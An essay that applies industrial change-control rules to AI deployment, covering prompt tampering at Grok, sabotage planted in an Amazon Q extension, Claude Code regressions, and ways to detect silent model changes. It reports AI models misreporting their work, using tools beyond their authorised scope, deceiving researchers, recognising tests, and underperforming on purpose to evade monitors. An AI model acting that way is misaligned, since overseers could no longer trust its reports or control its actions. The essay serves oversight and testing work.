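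The wording of the modification is also uncertain. Grok gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the text, an instruction to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. Platformer warned that chatbots make such things up, but Grok had described its own instructions accurately in February, so the text deserves some weight. It might explain why on 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, which The Decoder thought was a possible side effect. Golbeck's explanation was that someone had hard-coded the repeated response and made a mistake that caused it to appear far more often than intended. This fits xAI's statement, and the near-identical replies support it.

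Suspicion soon fell on Musk. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* noted that the day before, he had shared a video of white crosses with a caption claiming that each stood for a murdered white farmer. Grok had told users that the crosses commemorated farmers of every race. Gizmodo added that Musk was in the Middle East, where it is early afternoon at 3:15 am California time. This only removes a reason to doubt that he made the change, and Gizmodo admitted that it had no proof. It also suggested that staff might have tilted Grok in their employer's favour without being asked.

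At least four explanations fit the published facts. An employee may have acted alone out of conviction, or to please Musk. An executive may have ordered the change, in which case "unauthorized" is misleading. Or an outsider may have used stolen access, though xAI hasn't suggested this. The company could have narrowed these down by releasing the exact text it removed, the record of which account published it, and a description of the step that the person skipped. I expect such records exist, since the company knew the time of the edit to within minutes. Even so, the account record would show only whose account made the change. To find out whether anyone had asked for it, an investigator would need the messages sent beforehand and an interview with the person, and would have to be independent of xAI to convince many people.

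The industrial procedure, as a written rule, would have added little in May. xAI already required review, and somebody went round it.

### Making a bypass hard

Software companies can make unreviewed changes difficult as well as forbidden, most importantly by letting nobody publish alone. Engineers can propose edits, but only the deployment system has the password needed to change the live service, and it rejects any edit that a second person hasn't approved. For this to work, the company has to remove the direct access that engineers often keep for convenience.

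Approval should apply to an exact text, because otherwise someone could get one version approved and publish another. The deployment system can compute a fingerprint of the approved prompt, a short code that changes if a single character does, and the chatbot's servers can reject any prompt whose fingerprint isn't on the approved list. After the February episode, it would also make sense to show reviewers prompt edits separately from other changes, so that they don't overlook a new sentence in a large update.

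Logs record who proposed a change, who approved it, what it contained and when it went live. They are useful only if the people who make changes can't alter them, so a company should store a copy elsewhere. An alarm can then compare the live prompt with the last approved one every few minutes. On 14 May it would have gone off by about 3:20 am, before most Americans were awake. It would have to check the full text reaching the model, or it would miss changes like the one in July 2025. xAI's promised monitoring team was evidently slower, since Grok's antisemitic replies that month went unnoticed overnight.

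Emergencies need a faster approval route, because without one people will improvise their own. Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, users find a wording that gets past a chatbot's safeguards, and the engineer on duty writes a new line for the system prompt to block it. The deployment system could publish the line at once without a second approval, but telephone a manager and start a 72-hour clock. If reviewers have not approved or replaced the line by Tuesday, the system removes it. This route is meant for changes like OpenAI's late-night prompt edit during the GPT-4o episode.

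Automatic expiry is hazardous for a patch that makes the service stricter, because removing the patch would reopen the hole it closed. It would be safer for the system to keep such a patch when its approval expires and refer the matter to someone more senior. A patch that loosens a safeguard should lapse. The system could also tie each approval to a model version, so that a new model cancels it. The equivalent at Torrance would have been a variance that ended when the valve wore out.

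Someone has to be available to approve changes at night, which may be difficult for a company with two engineers. Tired reviewers can click "approve" without reading the change. Whoever administers the deployment system can switch its rules off, so doing so should also require two people and set off an alarm.

### A change from outside: Amazon Q

These controls are meant to prevent harmful changes by staff, but outsiders can make them too. In July 2025 an outsider added an instruction to the public source code of an extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant, telling the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped it to customers in an official release. It withdrew that version after the tampering was discovered, and said that no customer's resources had been affected.

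Nobody skipped the release process in this case, and it carried the stranger's text along with the legitimate changes. Anyone who approved the release as a whole would have approved the sabotage too. To catch it, the company would have had to trace every difference from the previous release to a reviewed change, and hold the release if any difference couldn't be traced. This check would be the software equivalent of a pre-startup safety review. Luck played a large part in the outcome.

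### Owners and executives

A deployment system can stop an engineer from acting alone, but it cannot stop an owner from ordering a change, because the second approver and the person who wrote the rules are both employees. Grok said in a cheeky reply about the May episode that Musk "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern" to alter its prompts. The reply is not evidence of who made the change, but its reasoning about an owner's authority is sound.

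Musk has been open about wanting to shape Grok's answers. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) recounts that he objected when Grok stated that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. The statement was accurate, but he accused the bot of "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it. The instruction to assume that media viewpoints were biased followed in July. Nothing suggests that anybody bypassed a control on that occasion. Management of change can require a review and a record, but an owner with the authority to approve a change may still approve it.

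Even so, the controls offer some protection against an owner. An order that has to pass through two named people and a permanent log is harder to deny later, and either person may object. Publishing each prompt automatically would let outsiders see the result, but only if the published text matched the deployed text, which it apparently didn't in July 2025. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* shows a post, which Babuschkin later deleted, defending openness because users should see what xAI asks of Grok.

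Stronger limits have to come from someone the owner can't dismiss, such as a regulator or an outside auditor with a copy of the log. Refineries already have regulators, though how much pressure they exert varies. After the Torrance explosion, California's workplace-safety agency cited ExxonMobil for having no procedure for running the unit in Safe Park, classed the violation as serious, and proposed a penalty of $7,200.

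## Testing before release, staged rollout and rollback

Reviewers approve a plan, but the finished work may differ from it. A fitter may install the right ball valve back to front, or a programmer's code may do something the reviewers never considered. Paragraph (i) of the PSM standard addresses this by requiring a pre-startup safety review after the work is finished and before any hazardous chemical enters the process.

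### Checking what was built

The review covers new plants and significant modifications. According to the eCFR text, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures must all be ready. A separate paragraph on equipment requires the company to check that it has installed parts properly and followed the manufacturer's instructions. Someone making that check would find that the valve's vent hole faces the wrong way.

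The more closely a check before start-up matches real operation, the more useful it is. At Flixborough, for example, the leak test never reached the pressure at which the safety valves would open.

For an AI service, the equivalent is to test the exact build that users will get: the weights in the format the servers will run, the system prompt, the classifiers at their live thresholds and the code that connects them. Testing the parts separately, or in a different format, can miss many problems. A developer who tests a model at full precision and then deploys a 4-bit copy might lose many of its refusals without knowing. In July 2025, tests of Grok's model alone would not have revealed the eleven old instructions that xAI's software was adding to the prompt. The reviewers should also confirm that someone is monitoring the service and that the old version is ready to restore.

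It is less obvious when an AI system starts up. For a simple chatbot, the first real user is a reasonable answer. AI agents, which use tools and take actions on a computer, can do damage earlier, while the developer's own staff are trying them out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, accordingly treats internal deployment as a separate stage with its own tests and monitoring. For GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026, the company had set up an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). (Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it.)

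### How many trials a test needs

The main part of the AI review is a regression test, which compares the new version with the old one to find behaviour that has become worse. Suppose the old version gives a harmful reply to 0.1 per cent of messages, or one in a thousand, and the developer wants to know whether the new version has doubled that rate. The standard formula for the number of trials that each version needs is

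*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is the old rate and *p*₂ the new one. The two *z* values depend on how often the developer is willing to be wrong. A common choice is a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good, which makes *z*₁ 1.96, and an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real difference of the stated size, which makes *z*₂ 0.84. (The 1.96 is for a two-sided test, which looks for improvement as well as decline.) The first term is then 7.85, and

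*n* = 7.85 × (0.000999 + 0.001996) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500

In that many trials, the old version would give about 24 harmful replies and the new one about 47. If the rate had risen to 0.5 per cent, about 2,900 trials per version would be enough, because a larger difference is easier to detect. Rarer failures need many more trials. Detecting a rise from one in a million to two in a million would take about 23.5 million trials per version.

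These figures hold only if the replies are judged without error. If an AI judge wrongly marked 0.5 per cent of harmless replies as harmful, the measured rates would be about 0.6 and 0.7 per cent, and the developer would need about 102,000 trials per version to tell them apart. The trials also have to use varied questions, since 3,000 replies to the same 30 questions reveal little about other questions.

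A change can pass every test before release and still cause many failures in use. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the rule of thumb that *p* is probably below 3/*n*. If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the rate is therefore probably below 0.1 per cent, which would still allow almost 10,000 harmful replies a day from a service that sends 10 million. A test of 3,000 replies has only a 0.3 per cent chance of finding a failure that happens once in a million replies.

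Developers can catch rare failures by choosing better trials, but not by running more of the same ones. For example, a chatbot might give dangerous advice only in very long conversations with suicidal users. If one conversation in 10,000 is of this kind, and the chatbot fails in one in a hundred of them, its overall failure rate is one in a million. A developer testing random conversations would need about three million for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure, but about 300 simulated conversations of the dangerous kind would give the same chance. The hazard review's job is to identify such conversations so that developers know to test them.

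Developers should publish the number of trials, since so much depends on it, but they don't always do so. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's description of the model's safety tests, gives barely any details of the company's internal test for hallucination, or invented facts. "It doesn't even include the number of test items," they said.

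Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. If a model had not got worse, a developer who ran 40 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, would still have an 87 per cent chance of at least one. Staff who are used to false alarms may start to ignore alarms. It is reasonable to repeat a failed test once on fresh questions, but not to keep repeating it until the model passes. A bad version with a 20 per cent chance of passing each time would have a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

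Developers must also run both versions on the same edition of each test. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) corrected GPT-6 Astra's published scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the earlier run, and noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests. Anyone who compared a new model's results with Astra's original figures could have mistaken a change in the test for a change in the model.

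### Claude Code, March and April 2026

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and editing software, complained that it was getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. Each was meant to make the tool quicker, cheaper or less wordy, and all three had been tested. Businesses that paid to use the same models directly were unaffected, so the fault was in what Anthropic had built around the models.

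| Change | In effect | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Older reasoning deleted when a user returned to a session after more than an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Claude Code became forgetful and repetitive |
| New line in the system prompt limiting the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | The quality of its coding fell |

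Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts. At the high setting, it sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results but was much quicker on most tasks. Anthropic changed the default from high to medium, explained the change in a message in the program, and later made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium. After more complaints, the company restored the old default. The tests seem to have been accurate in this case, but Anthropic misjudged what its users would prefer, and more trials wouldn't have corrected that.

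The second change had a bug. The code should have deleted the old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after a break, but it did so again at every later turn. Claude therefore kept working with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug probably also used up customers' allowances faster than they expected. Several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and the company's own use of the product all missed it.

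The bug was hard to find partly because it appeared only after an hour's break, and testers working through a list of tasks have little reason to take one. Two unrelated experiments also got in the way. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which accidentally suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. It took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Comparing the text the model was reading with the text it should have been reading would probably have been quicker, provided that someone tried it on a session that had been left idle. The same check would have exposed Grok's extra instructions.

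The third change added one line to the system prompt. Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write more than the previous model. The line was an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Staff tested it for several weeks, found no regression in the evaluations they ran, and released it alongside the model. While investigating the complaints, they removed lines from the prompt and measured the effect of each with a broader set of evaluations. One of these evaluations showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor. Anthropic removed the line four days after its release.

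A drop of that size is easy to miss. If a model solved 60 per cent of its test problems before a change and 57 per cent after it, a test would need about 4,200 problems per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Giving both versions the same problems reduces that number, but a few hundred might still not be enough. Anthropic's broader tests revealed the drop because one of them happened to be sensitive to the change. The company had written the line for one model but also released it to users of two older ones.

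Anthropic's staff did not see what its customers saw, partly because many employees were using a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features. The company has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public build. The three changes also affected different groups of users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general, inconsistent decline with no single cause. Early on, they were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints.

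Coding quality fell during these weeks, but Anthropic reported no loss of safety behaviour, so the episode should not count as a safety failure. It matters here because a harmful change could reach users in the same way and would probably be harder to notice. Programmers complain quickly when their code doesn't work, unlike people who get help with something harmful. If a line about length can get through weeks of testing despite thousands of demanding customers, a line that weakened a model's refusals might last much longer. An instruction to be brief could even affect safety directly, if it led an agent to omit from its final report that it had deleted a file.

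Anthropic's promised controls on prompt edits are close to what the industrial rule would require. It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continue to test what each line does. It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and has told its developers to restrict instructions written for one model to that model. Any change that might make Claude less intelligent will also go through a soak period, in which it runs for a while before wider release, and a gradual rollout.

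### Widening a release, and reversing it

In a staged rollout, a small share of users get the new version first, and the developer widens the release only if monitoring shows no harm. Because two groups use the two versions at the same time, anything else that affects users, such as a public holiday or a news story, affects both groups, so a difference between them probably comes from the change. When everyone gets a change at once, the developer can compare this week's complaints only with last week's, when users may have been doing different things.

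Staging also limits the damage. Take the service that sends 10 million replies a day, and suppose the new version has doubled the rate of harmful replies from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. Releasing it to everyone would produce 10,000 extra harmful replies a day, while releasing it to 1 per cent of users would produce 100. The developer could decide to stop the rollout if it found 30 or more harmful replies in the first 20,000, where the old version would give about 20 on average. A new version as good as the old one would fail this test about 2 per cent of the time, and the worse version about 95 per cent of the time. The 1 per cent of users would receive 20,000 replies in about five hours, although judging them might take longer.

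Whether a staged rollout catches a fault depends on who is in the first group and how long the stage lasts. A few hours would not have revealed a fault that appeared only when people returned to old sessions, and a group of English-speaking volunteers would not reveal one that affected Portuguese. The developer should assign each account to one version, because some harms build up over a long conversation. It also has to measure more than whether users like the update, since the small group that tried OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update before its release liked it.

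Staged rollout, like testing, can miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in a million replies would happen about once in ten days in the 1 per cent group. A three-day stage would have about one chance in four of producing even one case. If none appeared, the developer would then release to all users a version that failed about ten times a day.

If monitoring finds harm, the developer needs to act quickly. The PSM standard's paragraph on operating procedures requires plants to write down when an emergency shutdown is required and to assign qualified operators to carry it out. The software equivalent is a rollback to the previous version. A company could specify which monitoring results trigger a rollback and let the engineer on duty carry it out without asking anyone, since the previous version is already approved. Otherwise the engineer may first have to persuade a manager, possibly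 in the middle of the night, that a popular new model is harmful.

Rollback works best if the developer keeps the old weights, prompt, thresholds and code together and restores them as a set. Restoring the old model but leaving the new prompt in place would create a combination that nobody had tested. The developer also needs enough computing capacity to switch back. Even then, the switch may not be instant. OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback took about a day.

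Restoring the old version of an agent does not recover the files it deleted or the emails it sent. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot replace the copies people have downloaded. For these releases, nearly all the protection has to come from testing before release.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

A test stopped an OpenAI release in September 2026. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in the Wall Street Journal on 28 September that the company had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. The model was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help, so a test of ability alone would have favoured releasing it.

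Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It was less honest about its own work and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls scope authorisation. It would continue with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, published the same evening, quotes the company's phrase that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in its headline.

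*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, which goes further than Jain's description of poor reporting to users. The news followed disclosures that OpenAI's agents had accessed American and Australian government websites in ways the company hadn't intended, but *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) notes that the reports do not connect those incidents with GPT-6.1 Astra.

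The two regressions are worse together. If an agent exceeds its instructions and reports this accurately, the user can at least undo what it did or complain, but if the agent omits this from its report, the user may never find out. Such a failure would be very hard to detect from customer feedback after release, so it is a good reason to stop a model beforehand.

OpenAI could see the decline because it had a baseline, which it had lacked for sycophancy in the GPT-4o case. Less than four weeks earlier, its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra had described that model as better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. The timing of the cancellation was awkward, as OpenAI confirmed it one day before its annual developer conference (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

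Jain's statement doesn't say where the bar was, and the next release suggests that it allows some decline. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion, GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". Reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. OpenAI evidently considered the later regression tolerable, and it may well have been smaller, but readers need to know the limit as well as the result to judge that.

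The same tests showed that the GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, so OpenAI adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz writes that this partly solved the problem. An adjustment like this is itself a change, so the developer has to repeat the tests on the adjusted build, including the tests for unnecessary refusals.

### Models that recognise tests

All this testing assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would with a user. A steel valve that holds 11 kg/cm² on a test bench should hold it in the pipe, but some products behave differently when tested. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it, perhaps because the scenario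 is too neat or the temptation to misbehave too convenient.

OpenAI saw more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz thinks the earlier model was already highly aware, often without mentioning it, and expects test results to become more misleading over time. He therefore reads the two models' similar alignment scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. The scores can't prove this, but a simple calculation shows why the worry is reasonable.

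Suppose an old model recognises 20 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 1 per cent of all other situations. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.8 per cent. The new model misbehaves twice as often, in 2 per cent of those other situations, but recognises 70 per cent of tests, so its measured rate is 0.6 per cent. The regression test would show an improvement. More trials would only give a more precise estimate of the rate in tests, not the rate in use.

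Companies can look for this in the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. But according to OpenAI's safety overview, GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told it to evade their monitors, it could deliberately do badly in a test without being caught. OpenAI stresses that it instructed the model to do this, and that GPT-6 Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in its alignment tests. The first point is fair, but the second is weaker because a model that recognised the alignment tests would also do well in them.

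One remedy is to make tests more like ordinary work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a simulation based on tasks that the company's staff had given to Codex. Across more than 54,000 of these tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Real tasks should be harder for a model to recognise as tests than invented ones, so this is better evidence than results from scenarios invented to tempt it. But the simulation counts only flagged misbehaviour, and if the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, some of the fall could be because the newer model revealed less in its reasoning.

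The other remedy is to keep checking the model after release. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers have it use tools, and says this takes significant computing power. If a model behaved well only in tests, its misbehaviour would then probably occur under monitoring, and a staged rollout would limit the number of people affected. Monitors that examine the model's actions are more useful for this than ones that rely on its notes, because deleting a file leaves a trace whatever the model wrote about it.

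A staged rollout makes the first users part of the test. That may be acceptable when the likely failure is a rude answer or a badly written program, but not when the model might help someone attack a hospital's computers. For dangers like that, the sensible first stage is to restrict what the model will do and for whom. OpenAI, for example, planned to offer GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a group of testers at first.

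## Telling the people affected and keeping the record current

A change that passes its review, tests and staged rollout can still hurt someone who keeps working as before. To prevent this, paragraphs (l)(3) to (l)(5) of the PSM standard require companies to train affected workers before start-up and update the written record.

Other parts of the standard strengthen these short provisions. Under the eCFR text, a company must record the date of each operator's training and how it checked that the operator understood, so posting a notice is not enough. It must certify every year that its operating procedures are current and accurate. Employees have a right to see all the information the standard requires the company to compile. Contractors must tell the company about any hazard they find during their work.

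### When the drawing and the plant differ

In its guidelines, OSHA calls complete and accurate written information about a process essential. Suppose a fitter has to replace a pump. The drawing shows one pipe leading into it, so the fitter closes the valve on that pipe, drains the pump and starts to unbolt it. But two years earlier, somebody connected a second pipe from another tank and never updated the drawing. The fitter has followed the procedure correctly, but the second pipe is still full, and its contents pour out when the last bolt comes loose.

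The error also affects later reviews. A HAZOP team working from the same drawing won't ask about flow through the second pipe, because nobody on the team knows it exists.

For an AI service, the equivalent of the plant drawing is a list of the current model version, the approved system prompt, the classifiers with their thresholds, and the routes requests take between them. In both the July 2025 Grok failure and Claude Code's memory bug, the model's input was different from what the staff believed it was.

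### Who stands in the operator's place

A business that builds on a rented model is the closest match to a plant operator. It has written its prompt around the old model's habits, and its staff know which answers to distrust. It needs to hear about a change early enough to test the new version. If someone takes a minute to read each of 3,000 test replies, the reading alone takes 50 hours, so an email on the morning of the change would come too late.

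Clinicians are more like the maintenance workers OSHA refused to exclude. A psychologist may recommend a chatbot to patients because a study found it helpful, but the study applies only to the version the researchers tested. Outside testers have the same problem. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that regulators who assess a system only once assume that the provider will keep serving the same model.

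Users in distress are the hardest group to inform, because a company can't train them and few people in a crisis will read a change log. The company can describe the change in a plain sentence at the start of the conversation and tell the organisation that referred them, if it knows which one did.

### Tessa, 2023

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American non-profit, funded the development of Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. The fullest account is Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a clinical psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, helped lead the team that built Tessa. The team thought AI wasn't ready for people with eating disorders, so it made Tessa rule-based, with a limited number of prewritten replies to choose from. "By design it, it couldn't go off the rails," Fitzsimmons-Craft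 said. The team tested and studied this version.

Cass, a company that makes mental health chatbots, ran Tessa for NEDA free of charge. In 2022 it upgraded its systems and added what its founder, Michiel Rauws, called an "enhanced question and answer feature". The feature used generative AI, so Tessa could now write replies that no psychologist had read.

NEDA also had a helpline, which had run for more than 20 years. According to Fortune (2023), six paid employees oversaw about 200 volunteers, who dealt with nearly 70,000 people in a year. After the staff decided to unionise, NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, told volunteers on 31 March 2023 that the helpline would close and that NEDA would expand its use of automated help, including Tessa. NEDA denied that the union was the reason. WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* reports that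 the helpline shut in May. Thompson later said the closure and Tessa were separate decisions that people had confused.

Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa in late May and asked how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week, should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, and should aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Much of this is ordinary diet advice, but focusing on weight loss makes eating disorders worse. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, got similar answers and posted the screenshots. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent in her own screenshots.

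The two organisations then disagreed about whether NEDA had known. Thompson wrote that nobody had told NEDA about the changes and that NEDA would not have approved them. Rauws replied that the change was part of NEDA's contract. Both statements could be true, because a contract can allow a supplier to upgrade its systems without anyone explaining what a particular upgrade does.

They also disagreed about earlier warnings. In October 2022 NEDA passed on screenshots from Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorder organisation. Tessa had advised her to choose fruit instead of "an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". The wording soon disappeared. Rauws said that it came from Tessa's prewritten replies, not from generative AI, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Rauws also said that in early 2023 NEDA reported an unsuitable reply from the new feature. Thompson didn't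 know which incident he meant.

A dated record of every edit to Tessa's replies, with the editor's name, would have settled the argument about the snacks, and a written notice with NEDA's answer attached would have settled the one about the upgrade. When Rauws defended the change, he cited the contract rather than a notice.

There was no longer a guarantee that somebody qualified had approved each of Tessa's replies. It is unclear whether Cass reviewed what this would mean for people with eating disorders. A notice that reached the psychologists would probably have prevented the harm, because they had already considered generative AI and rejected it. NEDA's managers might have read the words "enhanced question and answer feature" and seen nothing to worry about. A useful notice would have described the effect: "Until now psychologists have approved every answer, and from Monday a computer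 program will write some of them." The same sentence at the top of the chat would have warned users.

### How a model changes without notice

If NEDA's account is right, Tessa's upgrade was a silent update, a change a company makes to a deployed AI system without telling its users or business customers.

A business that requests a model by a general name gets whichever version the provider currently prefers, but even requests for a specific model can be redirected to a different one. On 29 January 2026 Together AI, which runs other developers' models for customers, redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an entirely different model. Together AI recorded the switch in its public change log, but customers' software would have kept running, so it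 would not have alerted anyone who hadn't read the log.

Routing changes are harder to see. A provider might send some requests to a compressed copy of a model at busy times, or do so by accident. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse, affecting 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. A notice policy can't cover changes the provider hasn't detected, and these bugs went undetected for weeks.

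A developer can also retune a safety classifier without changing the model, its name or its version number. A pharmacy's chatbot might start refusing questions about overdoses, and the pharmacy would find nothing in its own records to explain it.

A business can avoid having a model change under the same name by pinning it, which means requesting a dated version that the provider promises to keep serving. The promise usually concerns the weights, so it may not cover classifiers or the provider's software. Pinning also preserves faults. A business that had pinned the flattering version of GPT-4o would have kept it after everyone else got the old model back.

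Providers eventually retire old versions, and a notice period gives customers time to test the replacement, as long as both versions are available at once. This notice period is the nearest equivalent to training people before start-up. Developers can't give a month's notice of every change, though. If attackers have found a way past a classifier, the developer should fix it immediately and tell customers afterwards.

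A change log can help people who notice a problem find out what happened, depending on what the company writes in it. The 3 September entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) introduces GPT-6 Astra and describes its improvements in coding, research and computer use. A list of what had become worse would be more useful to a clinic.

### Detecting a change from outside

Customers can also check for changes themselves by regularly running a full benchmark, but this is expensive. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day for $5 a day and stopped after 40 days.

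Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found a much cheaper way in 2025. Along with a reply, some services will return the logarithms of the highest probabilities that the model computed for each word or word fragment. The researchers send the single letter "x" and ask for one fragment in reply. The figures wobble a little from one request to the next, so they repeat the request and take averages. If *a* is a fragment's average in one period and *b* its average in a later one, the difference across *n* fragments is

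*S* = (|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + … + |*aₙ* − *bₙ*|) / *n*

To judge whether *S* is large, they pool the readings from both periods, split them at random into two groups many times, and count how often a random split gives a difference as big. If random splits almost never do, they conclude that something has changed.

In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking one model every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for an older method that compares samples of longer replies and $332 for repeatedly asking algebra questions.

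The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model served by one provider) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. They detected none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of monitoring. The average rate would have produced about six, so it seems a provider can keep a version stable if it wants to.

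Nobody outside the providers knows what the 37 changes were. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the companies, but xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The method also needs the probabilities, and only 23 per cent of the endpoints the researchers could reach returned them.

The 2026 study by Chauvin and Lalanne's team describes a way to detect model changes from replies alone. It uses prompts for which two different first words are almost exactly tied, so the model's answer flips between them even with the randomness setting at zero. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie. To find such prompts, the team sends very short ones three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Later it sends them again to see whether both answers still appear. Three replies to an evenly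 tied prompt will agree by chance a quarter of the time, but the chance of this happening with five such prompts at once is about one in a thousand.

The team found at least one usable prompt for 78 per cent of 131 commercial endpoints. In an earlier trial, it checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, including Together AI's redirection. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

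*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a method for catching a dishonest provider that replaces the model for only some requests. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how improbable each reply would be if that model had written it. Honest providers' settings differ, which makes all the replies somewhat more or less probable, so the method corrects for this general shift and then counts the replies that remain extremely improbable. An audit of 200 requests costs less than $0.16 in fees. Across 26 honest endpoints, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9 per cent. When a cheaper model answered one request in ten, the audit caught it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings.

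Of the three failures, the one that matters most for model updates occurred in the test that imitated ordinary use. The auditor never detected a previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform, at that rate, even after doubling the number of requests. The method also requires the model's weights, which rules out Claude, GPT-6 and Gemini.

For models without public weights, *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller with the official service by asking questions at the limit of the model's knowledge, where a cheaper model tends to answer differently. It caught all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no alarm in the 16 comparisons without one. But it checks only the reseller, not the developer, because it treats the official service as the standard. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites work in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to pass this sort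 of fingerprint check, so providers could do the same.

An alarm from any of these methods is only a reason for the business to rerun its own tests, since a harmless change can set it off. At the rate Chauvin and Le Merrer's team measured, that would happen about once a year for each endpoint, which is bearable.

The methods would probably miss a retuned classifier, because a test prompt like the letter "x" gets a harmless score whatever the threshold is. To notice a new threshold, a customer would have to send borderline requests every day and count the refusals, which would look to the developer much like an attacker searching for a gap.

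### Published system prompts

Users of a chat app can't easily run such checks, and the operator can rewrite the app's system prompt at any time. A public log of prompts would help users. As of late 2026, Anthropic is the only large developer that keeps a substantial one.

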